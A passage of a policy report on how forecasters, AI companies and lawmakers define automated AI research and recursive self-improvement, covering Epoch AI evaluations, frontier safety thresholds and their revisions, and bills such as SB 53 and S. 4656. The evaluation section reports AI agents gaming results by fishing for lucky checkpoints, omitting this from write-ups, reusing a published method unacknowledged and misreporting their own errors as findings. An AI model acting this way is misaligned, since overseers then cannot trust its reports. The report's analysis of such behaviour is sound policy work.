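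*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, sets more demanding milestones. The first major one is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its compute. The system does not have to choose which experiments to run. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a similar standard for all the intellectual work in AI research, including that choice.

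The AI Futures Project estimated that the superhuman coder would make AI algorithms progress about 5 times as fast, and the superhuman AI researcher about 25 times as fast. The first estimate is far below 30 because faster coding still leaves the other work to be done. Both numbers are forecasts about systems that did not exist, so they illustrate the gap between coding and research better than they measure it.

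All four milestones describe what AI can do. A company could require people to approve every training run even if it had a superhuman AI researcher, or require no human approval for a weaker system. A regulator would have to look at how the company worked to know whether the cycle had closed or whether people understood the results.

### What current systems still lack

For full autonomy, AI has to complete a whole research project, including deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval. Two agents, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from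 a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

Neither agent came close to matching the improvement in the human paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye credited it with 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains that did not count. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. As long as agents do this, people have to check every result, and that checking reduces the speed-up from automation.

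Newer models did better but still fell short, even though their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. AI therefore still has difficulty both coming up with new ideas and carrying out known ones. InnovationEval has so far used only one paper for comparison, so the result might differ on another problem. Owen and Bye also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

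Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the same requirements as an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

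Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why the 65% figure does not mean that 65% of the work was automated. Every output would have needed revision or rejection, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person who caught the mistake could fix it in minutes, but a research process without people would build on it.

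Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that would have to judge its own research.

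Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Epoch studies AI but does not build frontier models, so its test is better evidence about general research skills than about the work inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The disagreement at the CSET workshop

Participants at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed mainly about how fast the remaining gap will close. Toner and colleagues found that those with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they pictured automation proceeding in different ways.

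Some people pictured an explosion in the speed of research. AI might at first make research 20% faster, and the faster research would produce better AI, until research went 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as fast as people could manage alone. Tasks that were hard to automate would not delay this for long. In another version, AI would take over more and more of the research, but the gains would be too small to keep the process going.

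Others thought Amdahl's law would apply. AI would automate coding and experiments but not tasks such as inventing new research programmes, so people would stay closely involved and progress would remain manageable. In the "expanding pie" picture, people remain central because each advance creates new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, though progress could still be very fast.

These scenarios matter for drafting a law because in two of them full autonomy and rapid progress do not occur together. If automation fizzles out, research could be highly automated without a runaway increase in capabilities. With an expanding pie, capabilities could rise very quickly while people remained essential, so a law limited to research without people would never apply.

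Toner and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle the dispute in advance, since each group could explain away findings that contradicted its view. In 2025, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected rapid progress could blame the software and predict a sudden improvement once it was fixed. When AI automated more tasks, a sceptic could reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, and that the rest would be harder.

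The best evidence since then has not settled the argument. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR had found no bottleneck yet that would prevent further acceleration, and wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. The doubling is evidence against the view that AI would not speed up research at all. But under Amdahl's law, AI needs to remove only half of the original working time to double the pace, so the same result could be an early point on the way to an explosion or close to the maximum for a company that cannot automate the other half.

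Participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would mean outside the companies. Some thought that AI able to do AI research would also succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or to be slowed by physical experiments that have to happen one after another. If the second group is right, the main effects on the world would come some time after full automation inside a company, which would give governments some time to respond.

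### Is self-improvement different in kind?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that more and better assistance will not simply turn into self-improvement. Models have recently become better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Salvaggio accepts that this improvement is real but denies that it shows progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need, such as noticing that a whole line of research has failed.

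He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the models' work. The models could do the engineering but failed badly at the research. They did not take feedback or change course when an approach was obviously not working.

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In practice, a developer improves a system by replacing human judgement with an automatic signal, such as a test score, for one task. Something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. He compares a closed system that cannot do this to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. He argues that many agents running copies of the same model would not help much, because they lack the variety of ideas that improvement requires.

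*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* accepts that the traditional idea of one intelligence rewriting itself was mistaken, but argues that AI can still automate its own progress through many coordinated systems. One system might generate data, another write code and a third test the results. The next model could then be better without any of these systems improving itself.

Salvaggio's evidence about judgement is harder to answer, and Epoch's tests support it. But it describes current systems and does not show that judgement is a permanent barrier. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's models became better at suggesting a next step when a researcher had taken a detour, which is close to the skill Salvaggio considers missing. Some parts of AI research also provide an outside signal that does not degrade. For example, whether a training run costs less than the last one does not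 depend on what the model expected.

If partial automation and full autonomy differ in kind, the difference is therefore more likely to lie in how the research is organised than in any single model. A legal definition that required "an AI system that improves itself" would leave out a company whose separate systems built each new model together, even if no person took part.

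## Where do AI companies draw the line?

Several AI companies have published voluntary safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions for each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all include automated AI research. They judge it by whether AI could replace researchers, how much faster progress has become, or whether AI can run the whole process, and none of them requires a single system to rewrite itself.

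Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and contains two tests, and meeting either one is enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) has a lower level, High, and an upper level, Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) separates acceleration from automation. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) has one threshold.

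| Company and test | What has to happen | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost | Replacing the research staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | The company sees or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation | Speed, by a factor of 2 |
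| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Help equal to extra staff |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research scientist agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Full process, or speed by a factor of 5 |
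| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Speed, with no stated factor |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost | Replacing a team |
| Amazon | The model is capable of "replacing human researchers and fully automating the research, development, and deployment" of frontier models that pose severe risks | Full process |

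A company could cross some of these lines long before others. If AI doubled the pace of progress while people still chose every experiment, the company would meet Anthropic's acceleration test and probably Google's, but it would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level and Amazon's threshold.

Some of the wording would be hard to apply in a statute. Google's "any team" could mean every team or at least one, perhaps the one that tunes low-level code. Amazon's threshold also requires the models that the automated process produces to pose severe risks, such as faster development of biological weapons, so a regulator would have to predict the abilities of models that did not yet exist.

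### What crossing a line requires

At its Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At the High level, it has to meet a security standard that protects the model from theft. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind assigns each threshold a security level, which is higher for automation than for acceleration. It also reviews the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. In September 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds.

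Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its threshold without appropriate safeguards. If "deploy" means only release to customers, the promise does not cover Amazon's own use of the model.

Anthropic mostly describes what it plans to do. It intends to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically. It aims for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all its bug bounty participants combined. The company would publish the results, and at least one outside party would review them. Anthropic recommends stricter measures, such as security against the most capable states, for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

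Anthropic's firmest commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment applies when a competitor at a similar level lacks strong safety measures, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

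### Code assistance and synthetic data

None of the thresholds mentions code assistance or synthetic data. Both count toward a threshold only through their effect on research, so a company can use them freely as long as that effect stays below it.

OpenAI's High level comes closest to covering code assistance. Research engineers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, so a sufficiently good coding agent could reach this level even if people still made all the important decisions. The level is measured against 2024, so older tools that OpenAI's researchers already had, such as autocompletion, don't count. Code assistance alone would not reach Amazon's threshold, because AI would have to take over the rest of the research as well.

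Under Anthropic's acceleration test, code assistance counts if it helps double the rate of progress, because the test covers the automation of "research and/or engineering". But Anthropic excludes a doubling that results from more staff, more compute or "general productivity". An engineer who finishes more work because Claude writes her code has both automated some of her engineering and become more productive, so it is unclear whether her gains count.

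Until 2026, Anthropic also used coding ability as an early warning. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could not complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours could not have reached either of the research thresholds then in force. The test was a fairly easy way to rule out danger, but it became less useful as models improved, because Anthropic had to assess any model that passed against the thresholds themselves.

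Synthetic data also makes it hard to find a starting point for measuring acceleration. Anthropic compares current progress with progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", but doesn't say when that absence ended. If the routine use of synthetic data since about 2023 was a significant contribution, the comparison has to use models from before then. Otherwise, Anthropic could choose a later period, and the threshold would be harder to reach if progress was faster in that period.

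### Anthropic's definition from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024, when it introduced capability thresholds at which it would upgrade its safeguards. It was concerned that AI could speed up AI development too much for the company to evaluate the results. In March 2025 it divided the threshold into two levels with separate safeguards.

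A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have to protect the model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals its developers did not intend. This threshold was easy to picture, but people could disagree about what it meant to automate a whole job. Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

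The upper level concerned the speed of progress, and Anthropic gave a formula for it. The company estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train the best models had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold increase in compute, and improvements after the main training run a further threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

"Effective compute", which combines all three, had therefore grown about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of this growth within a single year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Crossing it required Anthropic to have at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model.

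Outsiders could roughly check this figure, since the baseline was a fixed period and two of the three estimates came from published research. But it did not isolate AI's contribution, so a company could have met the formula without any automation by buying chips much faster. Anthropic also applied the formula to "the world's most capable model", which might belong to a competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels on February 24, two weeks after the company described its difficulty with the entry-level threshold. The new test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This avoided the argument over what a junior researcher does and focused on the outcome that worried Anthropic, but it also dropped the formula, so the threshold no longer specified how to measure progress. Some readers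 thought the new test might mean doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) corrected that reading in April. It specified that a doubling meant a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities, and that automation had to be plausibly responsible for much of it. Anthropic also added the test of whether models could replace its entire research staff.

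The difference between doubling productivity and doubling progress is large, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. Suppose compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

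Researchers would have to work much more than three times as fast to achieve this, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling output requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, but she raises her best guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. These figures are very uncertain, as she acknowledges, but a threshold based on doubled productivity would clearly be much easier to reach.

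The April version also changed the baseline to the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution. This made the test harder to check, because nobody can observe that rate and the company has to estimate it.

In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest rate of progress it had observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. The change dealt with a case that the April version handled badly. Suppose a company used to achieve a ninefold gain every year, but ideas have become harder to find and its researchers could now achieve only a threefold gain by themselves. With AI, the company still achieves a ninefold gain. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but it is no faster than before. The company would therefore meet the condition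 on speed under the April wording but not under the July wording.

Anthropic explained that progress in such a case might continue at the same pace, and that it wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". For the same reason, the July threshold required that further acceleration seem likely, while the April threshold required only that it be possible. This is sensible if the worry is speed, but the company in the example depends heavily on AI, so the July threshold could miss a serious loss of oversight.

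To check whether Anthropic had crossed the July threshold, an outsider would need to know how fast its models are improving, including the unreleased ones. They would also have to estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI, decide how much of the difference came from automation, and predict whether progress would accelerate further. In 2025, a rough estimate of effective compute would have been enough.

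### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August risk report was an early test of the July wording. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

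METR, which had access to the private version, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

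"Less than two" was literally true of both the 1.97 and Anthropic's central estimate. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the error in any measurement of AI progress, so the public wording made the evidence sound much more reassuring than it was. The same could happen under any law with a numerical threshold if the company does the measuring and publishes only whether the result is above or below the threshold.

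### The November 2026 declaration

Anthropic used a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which companies must make before they sell shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

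On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the acceleration test applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. On November 9, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, the statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

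A good reason to let a company act on expected acceleration is that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof makes its safety decisions late. Google DeepMind's acceleration test has this weakness because it applies only after use of a model has led to faster progress.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, however, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR's own assessment put progress at about twice the earlier rate, but METR could not publish some of the material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. Cotra, who works at METR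 but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, had concluded on November 6 that the threshold had "already been crossed".

The declaration had few visible consequences at first. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. By April, Anthropic had launched the security projects on its list without waiting for the threshold.

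The case also revealed a gap in the drafting. Anthropic's commitments to delay development apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the research threshold. But acceleration is a property of a whole company, and Anthropic has now met the threshold without identifying a model that crossed it, so when those commitments apply could be disputed. A statute would need to specify whether the duty applies to the company or to a particular model.

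### Do companies move their own lines?

A company that writes its own threshold can reword it when it becomes inconvenient, and the timing of Anthropic's revisions supports the charge that it has done so. Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to show that its models had not reached that threshold. In April 2026 it ruled out the reading based on researchers' productivity, shortly after its research staff estimated in a poll that they had made a roughly fourfold gain in output. In July it made the acceleration test stricter, one week before the assessment date used in the August report.

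Other companies have also changed their thresholds. In 2024, Google DeepMind's example of its lower research threshold was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 its example was a doubling of overall AI progress, and by September 2025 it gave no number. In OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, an example of the Critical level was a model that could find and confirm a twofold improvement in compute efficiency by itself. The 2025 version uses the fivefold test instead.

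The companies' best reply is that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how automation would unfold. Anthropic (2026) said the February rewrite reflected more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the July version, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That reply is convincing for much of the wording. In 2024 it was reasonable to imagine that AI would take over a junior researcher's whole job before it changed a laboratory's pace. Instead, AI took over much of the coding and left people most of the decisions about what to study, so a test based on one complete job became hard to apply. The April clarification also agreed with the 2025 policy, which had measured the progress of AI models rather than researchers' productivity. And Anthropic would hardly have announced in November that it had crossed the threshold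 if it had revised it only to avoid doing so. That announcement is weaker evidence of candour than it might seem, though, because it was made to investors, who may welcome faster research.

Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the changes to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated progress required security against state-level attackers. In 2026, Anthropic moved that level of security to its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be correct, and the 2025 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But this is a reason not to act alone, and it would apply however well Anthropic had worded the threshold.

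The record therefore supports letting the wording of a threshold change as people learn more, but not letting the company it binds decide on the change. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about enforcement in its own policy, writing that third parties should probably determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

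## What do laws, bills and treaty drafts say?

California and the European Union already have rules that bear on automated AI research, but neither limits how much of it a company may do. Since June 2026, American lawmakers have introduced or announced bills that go further. Some would require companies to report automated research or require the government to test for it, and others would slow or ban it. Several of the bills don't define their most important terms, including "autonomously" and "self-improve".

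### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 does not define automated AI research. It regulates "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model training its own successor would not by itself count as a catastrophic risk.

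Automated research matters more under the law's rules on internal use. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They also have to send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. If a research agent could secretly alter the training data for the next model, the developer would have to consider that danger. This duty would arise because the agent could get around oversight, so it would apply equally to an agent doing other work, such as payroll.

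Legislators considered more specific duties in committee. According to a July 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee, amendments would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and transparency reports, disclose when a model exceeded a threshold, and document their response. Legislators then narrowed the bill. The changes included dropping independent audits planned from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a September analysis for the Assembly.

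The final version of SB 53 still requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company chooses its own. If a company includes a threshold for automated AI research in its framework, it has to follow it or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so the law gives some legal force to companies' voluntary policies. The company can still change the threshold, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

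Code assistance, synthetic data and data filtering need no exemption from SB 53, because using them does not trigger any duty.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of such risk, but a preamble does not create duties.

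The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission has been able to enforce the relevant duties since August 2026.

Unlike SB 53, the code directly mentions the ability to automate AI research and development, which it lists among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks. Every signatory must also assess the risk that people lose control of a model, and the code lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible cause. Signatories set their own risk tiers, and they commit to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

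The code does not specify how much automation is too much. A company whose model does a quarter of its research and a company whose model does all of it would have the same duty to assess the risk and justify going ahead. The second company should find going ahead much harder to justify, but it would first decide for itself whether its justification was good enough, and it would then be up to the Commission to disagree.

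The code covers routine uses, but they create few obligations for a company. Signatories have to describe to the Commission how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A developer that used its model to write synthetic data would include this in its description and could continue doing it. The code is also limited because, as Toner and colleagues pointed out, it is doubtful whether the AI Act applies to models that stay inside a company and outside the EU.

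### S. 4656 and Pentagon contractors

In the United States, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. This and the other federal bills will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

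S. 4656 would require companies that supply frontier models to the Department of Defense to report "covered incidents". Most of these are security failures, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data. Covered incidents also include "any materially concerning model behavior", and one of the bill's examples of this is "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems".

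The deadline for reporting such behaviour is seven days after the company discovers it, compared with 72 hours for a theft. If a contractor found on March 1 that a model had begun to design and run its own training experiments, the contractor would have to report this to the department by March 8. The Secretary of Defense would then have to notify the armed services committees of both houses of Congress within another seven days.

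The duty covers incidents relating to any AI model that the contractor has developed, trained or hosted, not only the models it sells to the department. It might therefore cover an unreleased model that a contractor used only for its own research.

The wording leaves it unclear whether a contractor has to report a model's increased ability to do AI research or its actual use for that research, which could come months apart. The list of examples begins with "materially increased capability for cyber offense" and continues through deceptive behaviour, weapons capabilities and automated research. If "materially increased capability for" applies to the whole list, the contractor would have to report that a model had become much better at AI research, even if nobody had used it for that. If it applies only to the first few items, the contractor would have to report automated research when it happened.

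The clause has no exemption for code assistance or synthetic data, but three conditions would exclude most routine work. The behaviour has to be materially concerning. The company must not have already disclosed it to the department, so a contractor could report its ordinary use of coding agents once rather than every week. The seven days begin only when the company discovers behaviour that the department's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. The department would have 90 days after enactment to issue that guidance, including examples of what counts. In practice, the guidance would define automated AI research, and the department could update it without a new law.

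### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is one of the few texts devoted to automated AI research and development. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in August. PolicyRisk's summary, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists it as H.R. 10180. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office presented it as a direct response to the employees' letter of July.

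The bill would add conditions to agreements that AI companies already make with the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signs memorandums with developers so that it can test their models before release. The bill would bar NIST from signing such a memorandum with a frontier developer unless the memorandum covered automated research in two ways.

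The tests would have to examine whether the model can "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. This standard concerns capability, and it is broad because a model can facilitate research without conducting any. For example, a model that filters training data overnight arguably facilitates development autonomously, even though it does not generate ideas about what to study.

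If NIST asked, the developer would also have to disclose how much it had used AI to build the model under test. NIST could request any figures the company keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much of this work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate. The word "autonomously" does not appear in this part, so the disclosure would cover all routine uses, from generating examples to repairing training code.

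The breadth does little harm because the consequences are so light. A company would have to answer questions about its coding agents but could keep using them. NIST would also learn how the work depends on people, which a simple share of code does not show. However, "human review" is undefined, so a company could count an engineer's approval of a code change even if she had read only a summary of it.

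The bill's main weakness is that it places conditions on NIST but does not require any developer to sign an agreement. A company with something to hide could refuse the new terms, and NIST would then be unable to test its model under a memorandum. A company that never planned to release its most capable research model would have little reason to seek a pre-release test.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

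Two broader texts would set national rules for frontier developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has not been formally introduced under that name. In July, they and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the House of Representatives. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same framework as the discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee.

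Both texts define catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, and neither definition mentions automated AI research. A model's research ability would count under these definitions only if it could lead to one of the listed harms. The draft would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compare countries' "progress toward key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". Automated research could be one of those milestones, but the draft does not name it there.

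The FRONTIER Act would affect automated research mainly through its rules on internal use. A large developer's framework would have to include its risk thresholds and how it decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. If the company had a threshold for automated research, the framework would link it to a decision made before any customer saw the model. The largest developers would also have to let licensed outside organisations assess whether their safety measures were adequate.

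The bill's definition of a "large" developer could exclude a company that concentrated on automated research. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory could spend several billion dollars on a model, use it only to build a better one, and sell too little to qualify. It would still be doing what worries the signatories of the July letter. SB 53 has a higher revenue threshold, which has the same effect.

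Successful automation could also take models outside the bill's scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. The same clause would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise this threshold but not lower it. If automated research cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model to a tenth, a model that would once have needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need 5 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold.

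Neither text expressly exempts routine uses in its definitions, and an exemption is hardly necessary because neither treats the use of AI in research as a risk in itself.

### Khanna's planned ban

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the strictest federal measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. He announced it in late September and shared a summary with the broadcaster CNBC. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, described the proposal from that summary without having seen the bill, so the bill's legal definitions remain unknown.

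According to the summary, the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) likewise called it a temporary ban.

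The agency would concentrate on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it. Employees would face criminal penalties for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system or for disabling safeguards or logging.

The meaning of "recursively self-improve" matters because Khanna's bill carries criminal penalties. If the bill adopted the narrower of Anthropic's two meanings, full autonomy, it would ban something no company has yet done. If it adopted the broader meaning, it would ban current practice at all four companies, including their daily use of synthetic data and coding agents. The summary also refers to an agency that "approves the activity", which suggests a third possibility, that companies could continue some kinds of automated research under licence.

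The summary also describes the ban as applying to models, so it might not cover a developer whose separate systems work together to build each new model. The finished statute could close that gap by referring to the development process.

Stan mentions no exemption for routine tools. Khanna based the proposal on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said he wanted it to "give voice to the AI safety community". Given that purpose, the proposal can leave hard questions of wording for later, but Congress would have to answer them before anyone could be prosecuted.

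### California's bills of December 7, 2026

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the new legislature's first day, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). At least three address recursive self-improvement. Work on the bills begins in earnest in January.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how companies use their computing power. Frontier developers would publish monthly accounts of their models and compute, and independent evaluators would check those accounts (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Companies would divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*).

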